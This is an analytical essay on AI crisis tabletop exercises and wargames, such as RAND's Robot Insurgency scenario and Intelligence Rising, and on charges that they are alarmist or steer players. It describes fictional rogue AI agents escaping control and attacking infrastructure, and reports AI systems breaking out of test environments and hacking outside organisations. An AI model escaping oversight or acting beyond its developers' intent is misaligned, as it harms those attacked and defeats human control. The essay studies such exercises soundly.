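# AI crisis exercises as advocacy tools and the charge of alarmism

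## What AI crisis exercises are and what critics allege

An AI crisis exercise is a meeting where people act out their response to a fictional emergency caused by an AI system. The players, mostly officials, researchers and company staff, each take a role, such as a cabinet secretary or the head of an AI laboratory. In many of the scenarios, an AI system has escaped human control. Think tanks, universities and AI companies run these exercises. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, reports on its web page *RAND's "Day After" AGI Games* that one of its centres has held hundreds.

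Critics say that some of these exercises spread fear or promote a policy the organisers had already chosen. They call the first fault alarmism, which means presenting a danger as more likely, closer or more serious than the evidence supports. Organisers reply that the exercises are rehearsals and teach people things that no briefing would. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

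### The vocabulary

In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles talk through an unfolding fictional crisis with a facilitator. Emergency planners have long used the format. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Tabletop exercises* describes informal meetings at which an emergency team discusses who would do what. Wargames belong to a wider class of exercises in which the players' decisions change what happens next. The term fits best when rules determine the outcomes. Wargames don't have to be about war; businesses run them about broken supply chains.

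People use these terms loosely, though. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) sort games mainly by size. The games range from a decision game that takes an hour or two, through the tabletop exercise, to a full-scale wargame that lasts days and can take a year to plan. They call their own game a tabletop exercise even though it has rules and numerical scores.

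The premise is what the organisers require players to accept as true. The facilitator runs the session. Adjudication means deciding what the players' actions achieve, by rule, dice roll or the facilitator's judgement. Some games give this job to a separate person or team, called the "white cell". One reason, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, is that players may distrust a facilitator's rulings, whether or not they say so. A run is one playing of an exercise with one group, and the debrief is the discussion afterwards in which everyone draws lessons. A sponsor is whoever commissions, pays for or hosts the event.

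Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to pin down. Roughly, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The cause may be a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, or it may be a plain malfunction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, went through the published definitions and found no agreement among them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for people to regain control, whereas the International AI Safety Report has in mind cases with no clear way back. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead:

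- "deviation", which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain;
- "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and which people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost;
- "strict" loss of control, which is permanent, as human extinction would be.

They also warn that without a workable definition of loss of control, people will raise false alarms over lesser events. Two organisers can both advertise a loss-of-control exercise when one means a severe but short crisis and the other means human extinction. A charge of alarmism that applies to one may not apply to the other.

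### A two-hour session from start to finish

RAND's format is simple and well documented, so it makes a good model. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format and reports on four runs of one scenario.

To choose participants, the team first looked for current and former officials whose offices had dealt with AI policy, then added national-security agencies whose work might be affected by advanced AI, and then people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's experts. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it, along with analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each session has between 10 and 16 participants, none of whom has to prepare.

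Players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator chairs it as National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of their office but doesn't have to imitate any real holder of it. The organisers then set the scene, which is 12 to 18 months in the future in a world whose politics and technology are otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the group on the crisis and takes questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve and which option it should choose from those drafted by the players' imaginary staffs.

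A second briefing follows, in which the situation has usually worsened. RAND's designers write both halves in advance, so nobody has to adjudicate. In a game with adjudication, a rule, the dice or the facilitator would determine at this point what the players' earlier choices had accomplished.

In the debrief, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first decisions in light of what they now know. Some groups also work backwards and ask what could have prevented the crisis. Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming specialist, regard the debrief as indispensable. They explain in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that much of a game's value lies in how and why people decided as they did, and that the debrief reveals their reasons.

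During RAND's exercises, notetakers record what players say and what the discussion seems to imply. RAND's analysts then compare the notes across runs and look for the judgements the discussion depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wished had already been written. The published report therefore reflects two rounds of interpretation, first by the notetakers and then by the analysts.

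### The main exercises

RAND calls its series Day After AGI. One common definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. According to Girven, the team had held 52 runs across nine scenarios by autumn 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. Smith and colleagues report on the Robot Insurgency scenario, which features AI agents that nobody controls, but other scenarios concern different dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

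Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities developed Intelligence Rising, in which teams run governments and technology companies that are racing to build advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, runs a game that developed alongside *AI 2027*, its published scenario of superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027. About a dozen people play, one of them as the AI. The nonprofit also invites other groups to run the game.

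AI companies also hold their own exercises in private. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have been playing through the public and political backlash that would follow an AI catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack.

Other exercises have been smaller. In *Responding to the Unknown*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, describes a session it built around ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the government's Privy Council Office hosted a full day of scenarios in spring 2025.

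### Teaching, analysing and persuading

Panda and Reddie divide wargames by purpose into those meant to teach and those meant to answer a question. A teaching game succeeds if the players leave better able to do their jobs, and an analytical game succeeds if the organisers learn something new. The organisers may use an analytical game for a first exploration of an unfamiliar problem, or run it many times to compare the results.

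Neither category covers exercises meant to persuade the players, or the readers of the eventual report, to take a danger more seriously or back a policy. Some organisers are frank about this aim. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising is meant to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and that they designed it mainly for teaching. The *Intelligence Rising* web page of CSER, the Cambridge centre where much of the work began, adds the aim of letting decision-makers stress-test their own assumptions. The game is therefore openly used for teaching, research and raising awareness.

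RAND's sessions also mix purposes, though less openly. A former deputy secretary who plays for two hours gets practice, and the notes on what she said become data. The report then lists capabilities that the US government might want to pay for, which is at least a mild form of advocacy. CIGI went further with its Canadian exercise. Its *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and, in the same summary, recommends that governments act immediately.

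The mixture of purposes matters because a design that suits one purpose can make an exercise useless for another. A fire drill assumes that the building is on fire, which is fine for practising an evacuation but provides no evidence of how often buildings catch fire. Panda and Reddie similarly argue that wargames yield data about the people who play them. (They were writing about games in which AI models replace the human players, which by the same reasoning yield data about the models.) An exercise with officials can therefore show how officials reason about a runaway AI system, but not how likely such a system is. Someone using the exercise to persuade can benefit if the audience doesn't notice the difference.

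### Three claims inside one charge

The charge that AI crisis exercises are alarmist propaganda combines at least three complaints, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Some critics, mostly people who study how policy stories and wargames work, complain that the designers build the conclusion into the exercise. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) sees the AI companies' exercises as following a script from thirty years of argument over cybersecurity, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. If the organisers stipulate all that, the players have little left to discover. Testing the complaint requires the scenario text, the rules and the facilitator's instructions. A second set of runs with a changed premise would test it better still, by showing whether the players' recommendations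 change too. Smith and colleagues plan something similar with altered versions of their scenario, though they aim to find out which capabilities would help most.

The complaint that organisers exaggerate the danger comes from different critics, mainly science writers and journalists, and much of it concerns talk of AI doom in general. In *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), an essay on the science site Mapping Ignorance, a guest researcher accepts that AI agents went on a "hacking spree" in 2026 but denies that agents "go rogue". That disagreement is about how to describe incidents that both sides agree took place. The journalist Sam Biddle, who does not think AI is harmless, argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the technology world is busy with imaginary doomsdays while a real scare between two nuclear powers went almost unnoticed. Settling whether the danger is exaggerated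 requires evidence that scrutiny of the exercise cannot provide, such as records of AI incidents, tests of what models can do and forecasts of where they are heading.

Lawson and critics of the AI industry's publicity also allege that the exercises serve whoever pays for them. Lawson compares "day after" exercises to content marketing, in which a company tells a useful story to a chosen audience, in this case members of Congress. Curi's reporting partly supports this charge. She found that the companies' planning concentrates on educating Congress, and that executives hope to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a first disaster. OpenAI told her that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable and uses them to prepare for a range of circumstances; Anthropic declined to comment. Lawson concedes that planning ahead is important and that some exercises are serious research. The evidence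 relevant to motive includes who funded the exercise, who chose the scenario, what the sponsor asked of politicians afterwards, and whether it ever published a result it disliked.

One of these complaints can be true without the others. Suppose a maker of smoke alarms pays for a fire drill. The company stands to gain from the drill, even though fires are a real danger. Whether the drill was rigged depends on whether the occupants could have found out that their existing alarms were good enough.

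### Open advocacy and true conclusions

A critic who proves that an organiser wanted officials to worry about AI before the exercise began has proved a motive, which the organiser may freely admit. When advocacy is open, the audience can make allowances for it, as a jury does for a barrister's closing speech. Deception also requires a false statement or a concealed fact that would have changed how people took the session.

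Even fairly hostile critics seem to draw a similar line. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 calls the *AI 2027* website a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers and has mocked it as "bad fan fiction", but says it would be somewhat less of a problem if its authors presented it as derivative fiction, which is how the newsletter sees it. The AI Futures Project says it was not trying to reach any particular ending. Both claims could be true, since authors can write a story without planning its ending and still publish it to influence policymakers.

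Steering is harder to judge because it doesn't require lying. It means moving participants toward a conclusion through the exercise's design rather than through evidence they can examine. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" the risk of loss of control because people often describe its potential scale as very large, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how it would happen. They disclosed this choice, but whether it also steers players depends on what the players conclude and what they base those conclusions on.

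Some of those conclusions may well be true, and the exercise may be a good way to reach them. Players in RAND's runs concluded that the United States had not worked out a plan for an attack like the one in the story. Two of the four groups included current or former senior officials in roles they knew at first hand, who could check that conclusion against their own experience. But the conclusion is only that the government would not be ready if such an attack happened. The session offers no comparable support for the claim that one will happen, because the organisers wrote the attack into the scenario. The briefing alone is not a good reason for players to think an attack more likely, though they might have one if, for instance, a colleague revealed that a safeguard everyone had assumed to exist did not.

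## How the starting scenario fixes part of the answer

RAND has published enough about its Robot Insurgency scenario that outsiders can trace particular recommendations back to the story the players heard. Smith and colleagues describe the plot and the make-up of each group, and give a long list of what the players wanted.

### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, each time with different people playing the president's national-security committee. Turn 1 opens just after a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. In Los Angeles 26 people are dead, services are failing across the country, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks abroad. The organisers don't tell the players who did it, but in RAND's synopsis of this turn the government considers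 shutting down digital systems "to contain AI agents", so AI, the eventual culprit, was apparently among the suspects from the start.

Turn 2 takes place a week later. The players learn for certain that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their motives. The committee has to advise the president again.

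The four groups were very different:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

RAND classed 17 of the 50 players as current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run. The third run consisted mostly of junior analysts. When Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs wanted something, that is some evidence that the request wasn't peculiar to one kind of player, but it doesn't support the scenario's premise, which all four groups shared.

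### What the players asked for

In turn 1, the players' response depended almost entirely on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. In turn 2, the organisers told the players who was responsible, which could reverse the policy they had favoured.

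Several of the players' requests make sense only if the culprit is a rogue AI:

- a means of counterattacking the agent, with ideas that ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics;
- a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and psychology, partly so that the government could try to communicate with it;
- a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up in advance;
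- rules of engagement for an autonomous opponent that exists mainly in cyberspace.

Players also identified measures they considered worthwhile no matter who had attacked, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These were hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

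Most of the other requests fall somewhere in between. After any large anonymous cyberattack, officials would want to know quickly who was behind it. Backup systems for finance, food and health care would also help against a hostile state, and so would a way to shut down the most vulnerable machines without shutting down all of them. But players asked for the backups in turn 2, when they thought the AI had compromised infrastructure so deeply that some of it might be unrecoverable. An official expecting a weaker attacker might settle for fewer backups.

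The "no-regret" label also applies only in a narrow sense, because players compared possible attackers while holding the attack itself fixed. A plan for disabling hijacked robots is useful whoever hijacks them, but only if someone does so on a large scale. A plan can also fit the label even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

The rogue AI was a deliberate choice. Smith and colleagues wanted a scenario that would shed light both on AI-enabled cyberattacks and on loss of control, and they saw the two as related because a rogue AI would at first have to act through computer networks. Within that, they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control" because of its potential size, and they offer no estimate of how likely it is. (RAND, which paid for the work from its own income and donors' gifts, says that donors have no influence over its findings.)

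### Other premises, other agendas

RAND's other scenarios show roughly what happens when the story changes. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario with no rogue AI. American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

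These players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help AI companies. They also looked for ways to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups called international cooperation, including with China, vital to dealing with the AI. In Two Moonshots, some players wanted to counter China's progress, and the group had to weigh measures that might make a crisis between the two countries more dangerous.

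The premise of a race put racing on the agenda, but it didn't settle everything. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. They had all heard the same briefing, so the disagreement probably owed a good deal to views they already held.

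Other games in the series show the same pattern. In the virus scenario, Shenk and colleagues found that players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. The main concern in the report is that safety nets would not cope.

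Small details of the plot can have the same effect. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The designers made FlowGPT government-backed, and one of the main topics of discussion was how painful it would be for a state to act against a company it had publicly funded. In turn 2 the designers added an equally capable rival model that anyone could download and run, with few safety constraints, and the misuse of such open-weight models became another main topic.

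This was not a controlled experiment, because the groups differed and the stories differed in many ways at once. Still, the virus probably had something to do with the demand for biological surveillance.

Requests that recur under several premises deserve more weight. Whether they faced rogue agents, a Chinese crash programme or criminal hackers, players wanted a government that could judge for itself what an AI system can do, and better arrangements for dealing with AI companies. RAND hopes to find more of these overlaps, and Girven says it will eventually combine what it has learned across scenarios, from Cyber Surprise to Robot Insurgency. Even these overlaps are limited evidence because the scenarios have so much in common. All of them place advanced AI at the centre of a crisis, and most put a small group of officials in charge.

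The choice of roles is arguably part of the premise too. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post objected that every concrete scenario implicitly fixes who may decide and who can overrule them. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency acted as a US government committee, and they mostly asked for things a government could buy or organise. A group of insurers or trade unionists would presumably have asked for something else.

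### What to do if it happens, and how likely it is

Players in an exercise like Robot Insurgency work out what the government should do if AI agents have taken over factories. The likelihood of such a takeover is a separate question, and officials need to answer both before they spend money on preparing. Suppose a backup system costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in an attack like the one in RAND's scenario. On these invented figures, the system is worth buying only if the chance of such an attack during its lifetime is above 2%. Experienced players can say quite a lot about whether the backup would help, but the probability has to come from events and research outside the game.

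In August 2026, Kevin Frazier, who hosts a podcast for the law and national security publication Lawfare, brought up AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI that had broken out of their test environments the month before. The systems then hacked outside organisations, which their developers had not intended. Such an incident is relevant to estimating how likely a larger one is.

RAND's researchers mostly keep the two questions apart. Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical and write about what would help "if" a similar crisis occurred. The publicity is less careful. RAND says on its web page, without an "if", that the games advance readiness for "a rapidly changing post-AGI world". Sytsma's headline finding is that disruption caused by AGI could outpace every tool the government has. A hurried reader may take that for a forecast, although the organisers had written the disruption into the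 scenario.

Lawson accuses the news media of "treating the scenario itself as evidence of threat", and of then treating the worry of serious people as a reason to worry. He is right about the scenario, but perhaps dismisses the worry too quickly. Well-informed officials who were already worried before the exercise may have had good reasons, which a reporter could ask about. But a reporter would be wrong to count their worry as additional evidence because they have since taken part in the exercise.

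### How the odds multiply

A detailed scenario needs several things to be true together. Robot Insurgency needs at least these five:

1. AI agents capable of such an attack exist within about 18 months.
2. Some of them escape human control.
3. They spread widely before anyone stops them.
4. They attack physical systems.
5. A week later, governments still haven't contained them.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose that each assumption has a 70% chance of being true. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes no difference to the chances of the others. The chance that all five are true is then

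0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. Someone who finds every step of the story likely should still give the whole story only about one chance in six.

The assumptions probably aren't independent. Agents capable of the attack would probably also be good at spreading. If the first assumption has a 70% chance, and each later one has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the total is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 46%. The total can't exceed 70%, because the full scenario can't be more likely than any one of its assumptions. If some assumptions make others less likely, the total may fall below 17%.

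The same reasoning applies to written scenarios. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe their story as "one of many possible futures". They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If a forecast spreads its probability over many years, even the most likely year can be unlikely.

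But the 17% applies only to one script. Officials care more about crises of that general kind than about whether the deaths happen in Los Angeles or the agents target factories, and many other paths may lead to such a crisis. Suppose there are four independent paths, each with a 17% chance. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.83⁴, or about 47%, which leaves a 53% chance of at least one crisis.

This time, assuming independence probably overstates the danger, since every path requires capable AI agents. If the four paths share the assumption that such agents exist and differ in their other four assumptions, the chance of at least one crisis is about 47%, still nearly three times the chance of the original script.

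The number of paths is as much a guess as the 70%, so these calculations don't show how likely a crisis is. They do help match each request to the right odds. Hardened power stations would be useful on many of the paths, so the larger figure is the relevant one. Rules of engagement for a silent AI with unknown motives would be useful on far fewer, so the case for them depends on odds closer to those of the particular script.

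### The case for assuming the emergency

Organisers can answer the complaint that they assume what is in dispute by saying that nobody can rehearse for an emergency without supposing there is one. RAND's "Day After" format has worked this way since before the 1995 information warfare exercises described in RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. If players could keep objecting that the crisis would never happen, they would spend their two hours arguing about how likely it was and would not find out who has the authority to disconnect a water system.

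Insurers make similar assumptions when they price risk. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate what an attack would cost without predicting that one will happen.

Smith and colleagues add a reason specific to AGI. They doubt the US government will deal with AGI's effects mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be so large and their form is so uncertain. They expect policy to develop through crises and particular incidents, which would make contingency plans valuable. They may well be right, but this is also a premise, and it affects the results. When a scenario starts after the attack, players will mostly ask for ways to respond to it. They turn to prevention when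 the organisers ask them to work backwards from the crisis, which happened only in some runs. In two of those runs, players discussed fitting shutdown switches to networked products and the security and civil rights concerns this would raise.

The comparison with a drill justifies the session better than it justifies the report that follows. A hospital that rehearses for a train crash finds out whether its staff know where the spare stretchers are, but it doesn't usually publish a list of equipment for the country to buy. Smith and colleagues say their lists imply areas for investment, "either now or in the future", and anyone acting on that has to compare the rogue AI with other emergencies that need the same money.

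RAND could check how much of its list depends on who the attacker is by keeping turn 1 almost unchanged and attributing the attack to a hostile state or a criminal gang in turn 2. The altered versions that Smith and colleagues have in mind might instead let players identify the attacker quickly or give them better-protected infrastructure. Those runs would not show which requests disappear when the attacker is human.

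### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project makes the bolder claim that concrete scenarios expose bad policy. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method, which is to try to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives. The group thinks many proposals for handling AGI fail this test.

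The goal of beating China to AGI doesn't determine what the United States does with its lead, so someone writing the next chapter has to decide. The United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, license the technology to China, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China catches up. A writer who proposes retraining programmes for displaced workers has trouble finding jobs to retrain them for if AI can do all office work and, soon afterwards, most physical work.

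The group also found a mistake in its own plan. Its draft had the United States and China agree to pause AI development, but much of the technology needed to verify compliance did not yet exist. The group added a crash programme to develop it, and says this changed its real-world policy priorities. This is one example, reported by the people who devised the method, but it is relevant because working on the scenario changed their own views.

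The AI Futures Project's example about liability law uses the same premise. In *AI 2027*, a leading American company is using an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can carry on and risk losing control, or shut the system down and give up its lead. A law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't help much at that point. The group accepts that a reader who mainly fears malicious use of AI might reject this scenario, and that liability could work if somebody is still around to enforce it. The verdict on liability law therefore depends on which scenario is more realistic.

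The group acknowledges that a policy can survive scrutiny without being good, and that even a writer's best guess about the future may be unlikely to come true. It also warns that writing a scenario can make people more confident while they remain confused about the parts they skipped, and that events seem likelier when they are easy to imagine. It worries most about becoming too attached to one scenario, so it wants policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

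The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), was a less demanding test. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend", which removes one obvious way for the plan to fail. The story was still detailed enough for him to find something to correct. In the same interview, he said he partly regretted that nothing important happens in it before a deal with China, because he thinks serious domestic regulation would be more realistic and would make the deal easier to reach.

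Scenario scrutiny is a better defence of a published scenario than of a two-hour game. The AI Futures Project wants people to argue about which futures are likely, so it invites readers to say when they find a scenario implausible, and it planned to award prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*. Players have to accept the premise during an exercise, so the debrief is their first real chance to challenge it. Smith and colleagues describe no debrief question about whether the crisis was believable.

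## How rules and facilitators shape the outcome

RAND's scenarios need no adjudication, but in games where players' choices change what happens next, someone has to decide what each choice achieves. If the American team blocks chip exports to China, for example, China might give way, build its own chips or invade Taiwan. The designers settle some of these outcomes in the rules, and the facilitator decides the rest during play. Through these decisions, they can lead players to a conclusion that the players think they reached on their own.

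### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried an unstructured version of Intelligence Rising in 2017. Players could do whatever they liked, and an expert facilitator described the consequences. The developers later wrote rules for much of what the facilitator had been deciding, such as what each team owned and which technologies it could invent. CSER's reasons for the change are that it made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise needed to run them. The change also meant that many of the experts' judgements were now written into the rules rather than made by the facilitator during the game.

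The standard game has four teams, often with two or three players each. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Every team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard (military), soft (influence) and cyber. According to the introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a game has four to six rounds of about half an hour. Each round covers two years.

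In each round, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its AI researchers among projects. The actions can be anything the players think of, so Tencent's team could run a recruitment drive through the company's video games. At least one action must be public, but the other can be secret. All the teams commit before they learn what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. A team that has promised to slow down must therefore decide whether to keep its promise before seeing whether its rivals slow down too.

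Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which inventions lead to which others, with one branch for language and another for AI that learns by acting in ever more complex surroundings. The top of the tree is what the developers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. On the way up, teams unlock products that bring them money or power, along with "concerns", harmful side effects such as disinformation. Global stability tends to fall if nobody deals with these concerns.

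A team wins by safely developing transformative AI, or by keeping its budget or one of its powers three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety work. The slides list no way for everyone to win. One player complained about this after a game in which he started out wanting an international institution for safe AI and ended up backing a reckless gamble by Alphabet.

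Dice settle uncertain actions, with each 5 or 6 on a six-sided die counting as a success. But before anyone rolls, the facilitator has to judge what the action could achieve and what stands in its way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed, for example, over how to resolve the nationalisation of a company and how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe.

The facilitator and players of one online game later published recollections that show how much a facilitator's judgements can matter. The teams had agreed to stop most research that would make AI more capable, but Alphabet broke the agreement. The man playing China had considered only anonymous cyberattacks. By his account, the facilitator told him in a private call that other countries would condone military force, and he attacked Alphabet's headquarters. The American team responded with nuclear weapons.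 The facilitator later wrote that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep its research secret, but the move had caught him off guard. He was not being dishonest in any of this, since a facilitator has to say how the world would react, but a different answer in that call might have prevented the war.

### Rules as arguments

In *Persuasive Games*, the video game designer and scholar Ian Bogost calls this kind of persuasion "procedural rhetoric", which he defines as "the art of persuasion through rule-based representations and interactions" (quoted in Matt King's *Procedural Rhetorics*). For example, a game designer can argue that unrestrained competition is dangerous by writing rules under which teams that compete without restraint keep getting hurt. Players learn how the game's system works by acting inside it, and may conclude that the real one works the same way.

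Bogost wrote about video games, but the gaming researcher Jan Klabbers argues in *Tensions Between Meaning Construction and Persuasion in Games* that the idea fits board games equally well. He also explains that the reasoning involved is the enthymeme, in which the speaker leaves out a step and the audience supplies it. For example, someone who says "don't trust him, he's a politician" relies on the listener to add that politicians are untrustworthy.

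Suppose that in a game of Intelligence Rising, the teams neglect safety research, one of them deploys its AI anyway, the dice come up badly and everybody dies. A player who takes this as a warning about real AI must assume that real AI carries similar risks. Nothing in the session supports that assumption, but it can feel like her own conclusion because she supplied it herself.

Whether this is steering depends partly on what players can examine. They can read in the slides that unsafe AI makes everyone lose, but the odds are less openly disclosed. When a would-be player asked online for the full rules, a member of the team replied that many were still under development and known only to the developers.

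### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox all helped create Intelligence Rising and ran 43 games of it between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours. Their study with Alexander Saeri, who did not facilitate the games, is the fullest published account of an AI crisis game played many times.

In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so they were not typical officials. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Universities, student groups and training courses accounted for 19 more, think tanks and other non-profits for seven, AI companies for four and insurers for two. The players' knowledge of the subject probably made their moves more realistic, but many would have arrived already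 worried about AI.

The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. For the study, each reread his own forms and listed what he thought had recurred, and Saeri led a discussion in which they grouped the answers. The findings are therefore the considered memories of the game's designers, and they use phrases such as "quite a few games" more often than counts.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and that as designers and facilitators they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". For many of the recurring patterns, they also list the relevant part of the game, which helps to separate what the players did from what the designers had arranged.

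| Recurring pattern | Rule or ruling behind it |
|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments, and global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | New AI products bring "concerns", which harm stability if no team deals with them |
| China nationalises its AI companies easily; the United States struggles to | Facilitators make the American team pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress or a legal challenge |
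| The few agreements to slow down or share development usually suffer a defection | Facilitators may ask each party in secret whether it will comply; stronger verification makes cheating harder |
| American elections upset long-term plans | The facilitator rolls dice for an election every two turns |
| No team delays deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns | None; facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost all games |

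The designers write that they built the game so that, unless governments act early, companies race ahead and create problems for governments to clean up. They therefore can't have discovered from play that companies outrun governments. They could still learn whether players would escape this cycle once they had seen it, and players seldom did. Some people on government teams were still working on misinformation while companies were automating jobs on a large scale.

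The finding that no team ever delayed deployment is more impressive, because the rules allowed a delay and many of the players cared about AI safety. But they were choosing at the end of a game, when waiting might let another team win and the only penalty for recklessness was hearing a sad story before the debrief. An executive with a real system would have to think about her family, her shareholders and possibly prison. The result is decent evidence that well-meaning people will gamble when they are in a race with one winner and little time left, but weaker evidence of how often real companies will be in that position.

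The facilitators' observations about China also need care, because they partly reflect how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. Players in that role tended to take safety seriously, and the three facilitators say that they themselves became more accepting over the years of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But most players came from Europe and the United States. Many were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones, and even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

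The choice of teams also affects the outcome. In early free-form games, the designers tried adding other actors, but those without an AI laboratory or the authority to regulate one rarely changed the outcome, so the designers kept to large companies and two governments. They later acknowledged that small start-ups had produced much of the most innovative AI, and that the game treated start-ups only as sudden outside shocks. The study's finding that a few actors hold most of the power over AI is plausible, but a game with four teams was unlikely to contradict it.

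### From the games to nationalisation

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw real-world recommendations from the exercises. They say leaders should expect rapid change, and companies and governments that care about safety should prioritize coordination and back their agreements with technical verification. They also say governments should consider whether they need strict regulation even before there is a scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm.

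The boldest recommendation is that governments study nationalisation early so they don't have to improvise it in a crisis. In the United States, this might require new legislation or the Defense Production Act, which gives the federal government powers over private industry for national security. The researchers want "ample safeguards" and preparations that address the companies' concerns. In their games, nationalisation solved the coordination problem better than anything else, especially when teams combined it with international agreements.

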